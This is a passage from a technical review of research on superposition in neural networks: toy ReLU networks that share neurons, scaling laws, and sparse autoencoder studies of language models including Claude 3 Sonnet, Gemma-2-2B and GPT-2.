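Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked why language models' loss falls so regularly as the models grow. They took a version of the toy model that stores and rebuilds features and made some features more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training adjusts the lengths of the feature directions.

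With little superposition, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss came from the ones it left out. How fast the loss fell with width depended on how sharply frequency dropped from the most common features to the rarest. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from interference. The average squared overlap between directions in n dimensions is about 1/n, and the loss also fell roughly as 1/n for a wide range of feature frequencies. The loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest.

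Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a part proportional to 1/n^α, where n is the model's width, and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore reduces that part by about 47%. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for another family, Chinchilla, from published results. Both values are close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

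The evidence that these models use superposition comes from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each possible next token. Liu and colleagues treated every token as a feature and found that the squared overlaps between the rows of this matrix fall roughly as 1/n. Random directions would show the same trend. Also, the head only reads out the results of earlier layers, so its geometry gives no information about whether those layers share neurons when they compute.

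The fitted losses are for whole models, and wider models also have more layers and many more weights. Liu and colleagues don't model the loss from the layers that do the computing. They assume this loss falls with model size at about the same rate as the loss from storage, and expect it to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, which have grown mainly by adding layers.

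## One hundred ReLU functions on fifty neurons

The limits on width and weights hold for every network, however its weights were set, but they don't show whether training finds solutions that share neurons. Much of the evidence on that comes from one small network, which three papers examined between January 2025 and July 2026. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three, so in this dispute he is partly correcting his own earlier result.

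### A loss that looked too low

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the network to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They wanted a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. It receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each number x. Its only nonlinear part is a layer of 50 neurons.

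A fixed random table E represents each input as a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and add their results back to it, and the transposed table Eᵀ then extracts the 100 outputs. A residual connection, a standard part of language models, carries the input past the neurons unchanged. It should supply the x in x + ReLU(x), so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs.

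Without sharing, 50 neurons can compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and output 0 for the other 50. The average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6 when x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so each function set to 0 has an error of 0.1667, and the average over all 100 is 0.0833. This figure is the squared error per output divided by the probability p that an input is active.

On sparse inputs, the trained network's loss was below 0.0833. Braun and colleagues described the network as performing more computations than it has neurons. They suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but could not settle the question, so they called the phenomenon "compressed computation" instead.

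### An unintended term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the residual connection does not deliver a clean copy of x. Let W₁ be the weights from the 100 inputs to the neurons and W₂ the weights from the neurons to the 100 outputs, each with the fixed table already multiplied in. Training then tries to achieve

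EᵀEx + W₂ReLU(W₁x) ≈ x + ReLU(x)

Moving the first term to the right-hand side gives the neurons' actual task:

W₂ReLU(W₁x) ≈ ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − EᵀE

I is the identity matrix. If the 100 directions in E were exactly perpendicular, EᵀE would equal I and M would be zero. A 1,000-dimensional space has room for 100 perpendicular directions, but randomly chosen ones overlap by about 0.03. Each active input therefore adds a small amount to the targets of the other 99, and training rewards the neurons for reproducing both this linear mixture and the ReLUs.

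Bhagat and colleagues then dropped the embedding, trained a plain one-layer network on ReLU(x) + Mx, and chose M themselves. They reproduced the original results with the M that the embedding produces, and a random M gave similar results. With M = 0, the network's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. When they varied the typical size of M's entries from 0 to 0.08, the loss fell until the size reached about 0.03 and then rose.

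To check whether the mixing was useful only during training, by guiding the network to a good solution that would also work without it, they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on clean targets. Its loss went straight back to the baseline.

### How mixing lowers the loss

A network with two features and one neuron shows how this can happen. Its targets are ReLU(x₁) + cx₂ and ReLU(x₂) + cx₁, and only one feature is active at a time. The neuron can compute the ReLU of the first feature and take no input from the second, or it can add the two inputs and send (1 + c)/2 times its activity to both outputs.

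| Mixing c | Loss if the neuron serves one feature | Loss if it adds both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 0.093 | 0.060 |
| 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 0.7 | 0.206 | 0.089 |

With no mixing, the two solutions have the same loss. With a little mixing, the solution that adds both inputs has a loss well below 0.083, even though its two outputs are always identical. The loss falls because mixing makes the two targets more alike. With a lot of mixing, the loss rises again because the targets then contain large negative values that this neuron cannot produce.

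A similar estimate for 100 features and 50 neurons, which treats M as a symmetric random matrix, gives the lowest loss at a mixing scale of about 0.028, close to the 0.03 in the experiment.

The weights of the trained network also suggest that it relies on M. The neurons read and write mostly within a 50-dimensional space, spanned by the combinations of inputs that M reinforces. The entries of M correlate strongly with those of W₂W₁.

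Bhagat and colleagues then built weights by hand from M alone, by factorising it into two smaller tables, one of them without negative entries. This network's loss was also below 0.0833 over a range of mixing scales, but it was higher than the trained network's, and the weights were less sparse. They did not find out what caused the difference. They also compared every network with 0.0833, which is the right baseline only for clean targets. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The exact mechanism therefore remains open, but the original interpretation still has little support, because the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

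Two methods for splitting a network's weights into parts did not reveal that the low loss came from the mixing. Braun and colleagues' method had found a separate piece of the weights for each of the 100 functions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied a newer method to the same kind of network. That method also split the input weights into 100 pieces, but the output weights behaved as a single piece.

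### Why squared error does not reward sharing here

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). They made each input active 2% of the time, so two inputs were active on average. Training with squared error still produced the half-and-half solution, in which the network computes 50 of the functions almost perfectly and doesn't compute the other 50.

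Sharing neurons helps so little for a geometric reason. When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the correct result is a 1 at that input's own output and a 0 at the other 99. The 100 inputs therefore have 100 correct output patterns, all at right angles to one another. But 50 neurons followed by a linear readout can only produce patterns within some 50-dimensional space. For any such space, the squared distances from the 100 correct patterns to it add up to exactly 50.

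The half-and-half solution reaches this minimum, with an error of 0 for 50 inputs and 1 for the other 50. An even solution can also reach it, with an error of 0.5 for every input. When inputs are active one at a time, the two solutions have the same squared error, and no arrangement of shared neurons can have an error below 0.0833.

The argument depends on the linear readout. Elhage and colleagues trained an absolute-value network with a ReLU on its outputs, which removes negative interference. That network did learn to share neurons under squared error.

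### What changes with the fourth power

At Lucius Bushnaq's suggestion, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the squared error in the loss with the fourth power of the error. An error of 1 still adds 1 to the loss, but an error of 0.1 now adds 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so the loss penalizes many small errors much less than a few large ones.

Suppose again that one input is active with the value 1. In an even solution, its own output reaches some fraction g of the correct value, and the signal leaks onto the other 99 outputs. If the leaks are as small and as equal as 50 neurons allow, each is about 0.1g. The total squared error is then (1 − g)² + g², and the total fourth-power error is (1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99. With the best choice of g in each case, the averages over all inputs are:

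| Loss | Half-and-half solution | Even solution | Own output in the even solution | Leak onto each other output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fourth power | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

By the same calculation, the even solution has a lower loss for every exponent above 2, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and measured how unevenly the error is spread over the 100 functions by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. A network that computes half of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest scores 1. Squared error gave 0.999, and the higher exponents gave between 0.028 and 0.046.

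The calculation also explains why the trained network's outputs are too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of a true ReLU's 1. Shrinking every output also shrinks the leaks onto inactive outputs, which far outnumber the active ones. A slope of 0.81 is almost exactly the best compromise in the table.

On the fourth-power loss, the half-and-half solution is 28 times worse than the trained network. A slightly better baseline, which adds a constant offset to the outputs it otherwise ignores, is 26 times worse, and a random network is 56 times worse.

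These ratios depend on the choice of loss. In a replication with inputs active 1% of the time, Borobia and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.00119 for networks trained on the fourth power of the error and 0.00083 for networks trained on squared error. Mean squared error is the usual measure, and sharing neurons raised it by about 43%. The even spread of errors was also measured only when each function's own input was positive, which leaves out the leaks onto inactive outputs.

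### The learned code

The input weights of the fourth-power network fall into two clearly separate groups. Each feature has weights of about 0.34 on 5 to 7 neurons, which form its code, and about −0.02 on all the others. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. Two features share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs share at most one.

A positive input activates the neurons in its code, while the slightly negative weights keep the rest at zero. A negative input turns off the neurons in its code and only weakly activates the others, so its output stays near zero, as a ReLU requires. The readout is nearly a constant multiple of the pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the linear map that comes closest to undoing them.

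Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by intervening on the neurons. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, they placed the activities that one feature produces on the other feature's neurons. In 100% of cases, the largest output was then the one for the other feature. The largest output therefore depends on which neurons are active and little on their exact levels.

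The network can also be rebuilt from its codes and only three numbers: one weight for neurons inside a code, one for neurons outside it, and one scale for the readout. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whose two layers have 10,000 separately adjustable weights. Artificial codes worked about as well. With five neurons per feature, arranged so that every neuron has the same load and overlaps are small, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's. Without the step that reduces overlaps, it was 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's.

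Some of the remaining difference comes from unequal weights within each code. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, but this explains only about two thirds of the variation, and the weights still vary when every neuron serves the same number of features.

This is much stronger evidence than a low loss, because there is no mixing term left to exploit, the codes explain how the network works, and moving activity between codes has the predicted effect. The sparse codes also partly resemble the random subsets in the hand-built AND network, but that network combines pairs of yes/no features and has a guaranteed error bound.

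### How many active features the code can handle

In their replication, Borobia and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on the number of active features, using a simplified test in which every active feature has the value 1. They counted an answer as correct only if all 100 outputs were on the right side of 0.5.

The fourth-power networks were correct on every trial with three active features, on 84% with four and on 43% with six. The squared-error networks were correct on only 49% of trials with a single active feature, as one would expect if they ignore half the features.

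Borobia and colleagues also report that the squared-error networks' answers matched those of a purely linear readout on 99.1% of test inputs, compared with 21.8% for the fourth-power networks. They conclude that the squared-error networks maintain a linear code. This result is hard to interpret because the test inputs were only ever 0 or 1. A ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so a network that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly would also look linear on these inputs.

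Their comparison with untrained codes is more informative. For each code, they calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible to detect reliably by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. The calculation uses the neurons' inputs, before the ReLU.

| Neurons | Features | Limit for fourth-power codes | Limit for random codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
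| 100 | 200 | 6 | 4 |
| 200 | 400 | 8 | 6 |
| 400 | 800 | 10 | 8 |

Training improves the code, but random weights already provide most of this capacity. The relative advantage of training, calculated from unrounded values, shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Borobia and colleagues gave every network the same number of training steps, so the largest ones may have had too little training.

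This measure is useful partly because it separates the two trained solutions without requiring anyone to reverse-engineer them. The distance from the smallest possible interference also separates them, but it can't distinguish a trained code from a random one. The fourth-power code's interference is within 0.1% of the minimum and a random code's is within 2%, while the squared-error code's is 19 times the minimum. An efficient-looking arrangement of directions is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything.

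### A similar code and a shortcut

Gibson, who devised the exact method for running one circuit at a time, found a similar code in a different task. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), a small ReLU network has to spread probability over a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than the network's number of dimensions. Its output only has to show which tokens are active, whereas the fourth-power network also has to reproduce their values.

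A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items are in a set. Each item has a few assigned positions in a row of bits, and adding the item sets those bits to 1. An item counts as present if all its bits are 1. The filter never misses an item, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there, because other items have set the same bits.

Gibson's network gives each token a sparse code of this kind. Its hidden layer approximately combines the codes of all active tokens, and a linear readout scores each token by how well its code matches the result. Gibson stresses that this is a toy network and that the explanation of its weights is incomplete. As with the fourth-power network, the unexplained parts include unequal weights within a code and a readout that differs slightly from the pseudoinverse. Because two different tasks led to such similar codes, the fourth-power result is less likely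 to be a peculiarity of one set-up.

Another toy task shows that a network can save neurons without superposition. The network receives a first and last name and has to decide whether they belong to one of eight famous athletes. A hand-built solution with six neurons assigns each athlete a code of three neurons. "Peyton Manning" activates all three neurons in his code, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two, which is too few to pass the threshold. For 64 athletes, this method needs only 12 neurons.

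A trained network with six neurons used this method only in part. Some of its neurons worked in pairs and used a different method, in which each first name gets a number and the matching last name gets the opposite number, such as +2 for "Peyton" and −2 for "Manning". If the names match, the numbers add up to zero. If they don't, the sum is positive or negative, so one of the two neurons, ReLU(sum) or ReLU(−sum), becomes active and counts against the match.

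A second hand-built network uses only these two neurons and can recognise any number of athletes, as long as no two share a name. It computes a single function, whether two numbers cancel, so counting names per neuron would wrongly suggest an extreme case of superposition. Its output doesn't record which athlete it recognised, so a later layer could not use it to look up the athlete's sport. Adding names also requires more precision, because each name needs its own number. In a trained two-neuron version, random changes of about 10% to the weights were enough to reduce accuracy.

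### From the fourth power to ordinary training

Neurons can be shared without training on the fourth power of the error, which matters because people rarely train networks that way. The absolute-value network is one example. Newgas also obtained shared neurons, with a loss that gave extra weight to the rare true ANDs. In each case, small errors on inactive outputs add little to the loss compared with missing an active one, because of a high exponent, a ReLU that removes interference, or a larger weight on active outputs.

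Training may also favour sharing neurons in language models. Their loss is computed from the probability they assign to the next token, without comparing their hidden features with correct values. A small leak doesn't raise the loss if a later nonlinear step removes it, while a missing feature can change the prediction. However, none of these experiments measures how strongly a language model's loss penalises errors of different sizes in its hidden features.

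The toy task is also as easy as the absolute-value task, with a separate input for each output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did try embedding the inputs in a smaller space. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the error was still spread over all the functions, but less evenly, with a score of 0.20 instead of 0.03. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the score was 0.06. They checked only this score for both versions, and did not look for the codes or repeat the swap test.

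With only one computing layer, the network also avoids the errors that carry over from layer to layer in deeper hosts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training would still produce shared codes in deeper networks, and whether those networks would learn something like the error-correcting layers of the hand-built constructions.

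## What sparse dictionaries find in language models

To test whether a language model's features share neurons, researchers first have to find the features. One way is to choose a property in advance and search for it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes restricted to a few neurons at a time to detect word pairs such as "social security" in the Pythia models. Recognising this pair means detecting "security" directly after "social", which is an AND of two features. In the early layers, the relevant neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases, but a small set of them together picked out the pair. This looks much like the overlapping codes in the small AND networks. Probing can't get much closer to testing the hypothesis, because it finds only the properties researchers thought to look for, and a few word pairs don't show how many others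 use the same neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that proposes the whole list of features itself. It trains on the activations of the model under study. Let h be the n activations of one layer on one token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder computes

a = ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)

h' = W₂a + b

The first line is the encoder. It turns the n activations into a much longer list a, with one number for each entry in a dictionary. The second line rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the columns of W₂. These columns are the dictionary, and each is a direction in the space of activations. The constants b and c are learned too. Training reduces the loss

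L = ‖h − h'‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the activity of each entry, at a rate λ that the researcher sets. In the basic version, the columns of W₂ have length 1, since otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by making the activities tiny and the columns long. Some newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activities on each token.

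This loss does not take into account meaning or the model's output. Researchers hope that the few directions that best rebuild the activations are also the features the model uses. If the model is a noisy simulation of a larger sparse network, a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has dimensions should contain directions that are rarely active and easy to interpret. Changing one of them should change the model's output in a way that fits that direction's interpretation.

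### Seven directions per neuron

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tested this prediction on a one-layer transformer language model with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and studied one with 4,096 entries in most detail. Of its entries, 168 were never active on 100 million tokens and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. That leaves about 3,600, or seven per neuron. A typical entry was active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

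This method is fairly weak by design. Its encoder is one linear map and a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as a layer of the model. A more powerful search for sparse explanations might recover features that the model cannot read. The restriction is right for the simulation hypothesis because later layers of the host network must also be able to read the features.

To judge interpretability, one of the researchers scored only 162 dictionary entries and neurons in total, without knowing which were which. Scores went up to 14 and reflected how specific an explanation was and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effect on the output. The median score was 12 for samples from dictionary entries and 0 for neurons, for which the researcher usually couldn't form any hypothesis. In a larger automated test, the language model Claude used an explanation to predict which tokens the entry or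 neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One dictionary entry responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Its direction has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons. The neuron that follows the entry most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Different languages seldom appear together, so they are good candidates for sharing neurons. When Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held this entry at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

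Most other directions are also spread over many neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the directions and two to ten neurons for another 4%, while the remaining 92% involved more than ten neurons.

The dictionary loses part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement to its predictions. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. These percentages make the method look better than it is, because they compare the rebuilt layer with no layer at all. A new transformer trained with a small layer of neurons had similarly high figures.

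The contrast with neurons is also weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, with an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The usual loss for language models is therefore lower with a polysemantic neuron, even when there is no larger network to simulate.

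### Millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds its results to. Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

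| Dictionary entries | Share that were dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Fewer than 300 dictionary entries were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic did not publish the model's width, so outsiders can't calculate the number of entries per dimension.

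Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, wrote explanations for 100 random dictionary entries and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict how active each would be on new text. Its predictions were considerably better for the entries. Of the entries tested, 82% had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every neuron in the earlier layers, so the dictionary had not simply rediscovered neurons.

In the best-known intervention, Templeton and colleagues held an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, and the model described itself as the bridge. Another intervention, closer to computation, used an entry that is active on code for functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and held this entry at five times its highest normal value. The model output 3 and described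 the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

Values this large never occur in ordinary use, so these edits show what a direction can cause but not how much it normally contributes. Turning an entry off tests that better. For the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the researchers turned off active entries to see which ones made "sad" a more likely continuation than "happy". The two with the largest effect were the entries for wanting to be alone and for sadness.

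### Readable features in random networks

A dictionary could find interpretable directions simply because text has structure. Most words are rare and each word has its own input vector, so even an untrained network receives sparse, meaningful inputs and passes some of that structure on.

Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the weights of their transformer and training a new dictionary on it. The entries from the shuffled model had a higher median score on the automated test of explanations than those from the trained model. Many of the shuffled model's entries responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which made them easy to explain and predict. The human scorer still rated the trained model's entries higher, partly because the scale used for human scoring also counted the entries' effects on the output.

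In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In a second, they did the same but kept the trained input vectors, and in a third they used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

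They trained TopK dictionaries with 64 entries per dimension and up to 32 entries active at once, then sampled 100 entries from each dictionary. A language model wrote a description of each entry. They then gave it passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to classify whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version.

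Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each entry responds to. This number rises from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stays low in the random models. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that dictionaries find something extra in trained models.

Interventions, in which someone edits an entry or switches it off, are the best reply to these results. A sparse autoencoder is trained without information about how the rest of the model uses the activations, so if an entry for Arabic script also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the training can't have created that match. There is also no reason to expect the match in a network with shuffled weights. But interventions support only the individual entries they have tested, not the millions of others whose only evidence is a good description.

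### Dictionaries with random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the dictionary. The experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries with 73,728 entries, of which about 160 were active at once. One baseline fixed every direction at a random starting value and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions. A third let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more.

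The scores below are for one popular type of sparse autoencoder. "Concept detection" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single entry, where guessing would score 0.50. "Fact editing" measures whether swapping entries can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
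| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder, trained directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The dictionary kept near its random start scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that a dictionary has found real features.

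That conclusion seems right, but the result is easy to overstate because the paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches full training on all of them. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on fact editing, across two models, three layers and several versions.

A dictionary constrained to stay near its random start can also still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, while two random directions in this space typically overlap by only 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts that 0.6 to about 0.3. Under the tighter limit, the score for variance explained fell to 0.69, while concept detection and fact editing fell to 0.64 and 0.68,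 which are still surprisingly high.

The other baselines are only partly random. Their directions are fixed, but a trained encoder can still learn when to activate each entry, and the concept test uses those activities. The editing test involves learning which set of entries to swap, so a dictionary can pass without any single entry representing "country". The scores mostly show how easy the tests are to pass, and they don't establish that the trained directions are arbitrary.

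In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations so that they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of these closely matched only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

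This test was hard because, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the interference in a simple reading is typically √(20/100), or about 0.45, for a signal of about 1. TopK's success nevertheless shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, and that the other three types reconstructed the activations reasonably well without finding them.

When some features were much more common than others, as they are in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, while the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common. Under the distribution used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can rebuild much of the signal while missing nearly all the rare features. TopK's advantage does not carry over to language models, where its randomised versions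 again scored close to the fully trained one.

### Features that split, change or never appear

Larger dictionaries add missing features and also divide existing ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary with 512 entries had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three. One responds mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts. Of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

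Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model may have clusters of very similar features. A small dictionary would then be coarse but not wrong, because it summarises each cluster while a large one shows the cluster's members. The entries in larger dictionaries do have more specific effects. An entry for "the" in general mathematics makes "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, while one for "the" in machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

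A dictionary's entries also depend on the training run. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Some features do recur, even in a different network. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random weights, gave it its own dictionary, and looked for the best match to each entry of the first. The median correlation between matched entries was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for matched neurons. For the Arabic entry it was 0.91. Still, a median of 0.72 is too low to treat either dictionary as the definitive list of features.

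Sparse dictionaries lack entries for some things a model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model may still represent the others through combinations. For example, entries for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City.

The reconstruction error is a more serious gap. The dictionaries miss up to 35% of the variance in the Claude activations, and even the fully trained Gemma dictionary misses 15%. If the missing part consists of rare features, as in the artificial data, larger dictionaries should gradually recover it. But it could also contain interference, or information that no small set of directions describes well, and we can't tell which of these it is from the size of the error.

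### Why dictionary size does not measure the simulated network

The researchers chose the size of each dictionary before training it, and Bricken and colleagues obtained interpretable entries from the same 512 neurons with dictionaries of very different sizes. The width of the network being simulated therefore can't be read from the number of entries, which would imply a width of at least 12 million for Claude 3 Sonnet.

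Templeton and colleagues checked whether their dictionaries had entries for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared this with how often each name appears in text. A concept had an even chance of getting its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. With 12 million live entries, that is roughly one mention in 12 million words. A concept mentioned once in a billion words would need a dictionary with about a billion live entries for the same chance. The number of concepts found therefore depends heavily on the dictionary's size and on how common the concepts are in text.

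Even a perfect reconstruction would not show how many features a layer stores. Suppose a layer has two neurons that together store one angle, as a point on a circle. A dictionary with 100 directions evenly spaced around the circle, one active at a time, explains more than 99.9% of the variance. Each entry is active on 1% of inputs and has a clear meaning, such as "between 36 and 40 degrees". This dictionary is excellent by every usual measure and has 50 features per neuron, but the layer stores a single quantity in two numbers and uses no superposition.

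Real models may contain such continuous families. Bricken and colleagues suggest that these could explain why features keep splitting, and that there may then be no correct number of features to find. The number of dictionary entries is a lower bound on the number of features in the model only if different entries stand for different features, and splitting puts that in doubt.

### Stored features and shared neurons

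The Claude and Gemma dictionaries describe the residual stream, not a layer of neurons. The residual stream combines the tokens' input vectors with the outputs of all earlier layers. Finding more features than dimensions there is evidence that the stream stores features in superposition, but a separate neuron could have computed each one. Bricken's model has four neurons for each dimension of its residual stream. At that ratio, twelve layers of a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B would contain about 110,000 neurons, more than the 73,728 entries in the dictionary.

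The one-layer model is better evidence because its dictionary describes the neurons' activations after the ReLU. The dictionary has about seven live entries per neuron, and most of their directions are spread over many neurons. But a property that can be read from the neurons' outputs may already have been readable from their inputs. Arabic script, for instance, is largely visible in the current token. A layer can also contain readable ANDs that nobody trained it to compute, as the theorem about random networks showed.

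The autoencoder may also do some of the computing. Its encoder is itself a layer of neurons, with 4,096 ReLUs in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most. Suppose a model stores "dog" and "car" in two perpendicular directions and never combines them. An encoder neuron that adds the two readings and subtracts a threshold will still respond only to a dog in a car. The sparsity penalty encourages this because, if both features are active at strength 1, it is 2λ for two separate entries but only 1.41λ for one combined entry. The dictionary would then list a "dog in a car" feature that the model doesn't have.

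Bricken and colleagues consider whether the dictionary could have assembled entries such as "the" in physics from an entry for "the" and an entry for physics. They think the model itself represents at least some of these combinations. If it only added the effects of the two separate features, it would favour words that follow "the" and words common in physics, whereas a dedicated feature allows a sharper prediction of nouns that follow "the" in physics. Such features would therefore be useful to the model, but the dictionary alone can't confirm that the model has learned them.

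Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence they need. On their scale, the edits to Claude support a stronger claim than a successful probe does, because they show that later layers respond to certain directions. The edits don't identify the neurons that produced the feature. To show that neurons are reused, a researcher would have to trace a combination such as "social security" from its separate parts, through particular neurons, to the output, and then find unrelated combinations that depend on the same neurons. Dictionaries supply candidates for this test, and researchers also use dictionary directions to perturb activations and build replacement networks.

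## Whether language models correct interference

Researchers can't use sparse dictionaries to establish that a language model computes on shared neurons, but they can test whether its later layers remove noise. A deep network that computes in superposition has to remove interference between layers, so it should also remove small amounts of noise that researchers add to its activations.

The correction also has to depend on direction, since it must remove noise and keep features. Suppose a layer removes every feature reading below 1/3, like the rounding step in the hand-built networks. A push of length 0.4 along the "car" direction gives a reading of 0.4, which the layer keeps. If the "car" and "dog" directions are perpendicular, a push of the same length halfway between them gives a reading of only 0.28 for each, and the layer removes both. The mixed push has no effect until its length reaches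 0.47. The network should therefore react more to a push along one feature than to an equal push along a mixture.

### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for noise removal in GPT-2 Small by rotating the residual stream in random directions near the start of the model. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then changed quickly. The range over which predictions barely change is called an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

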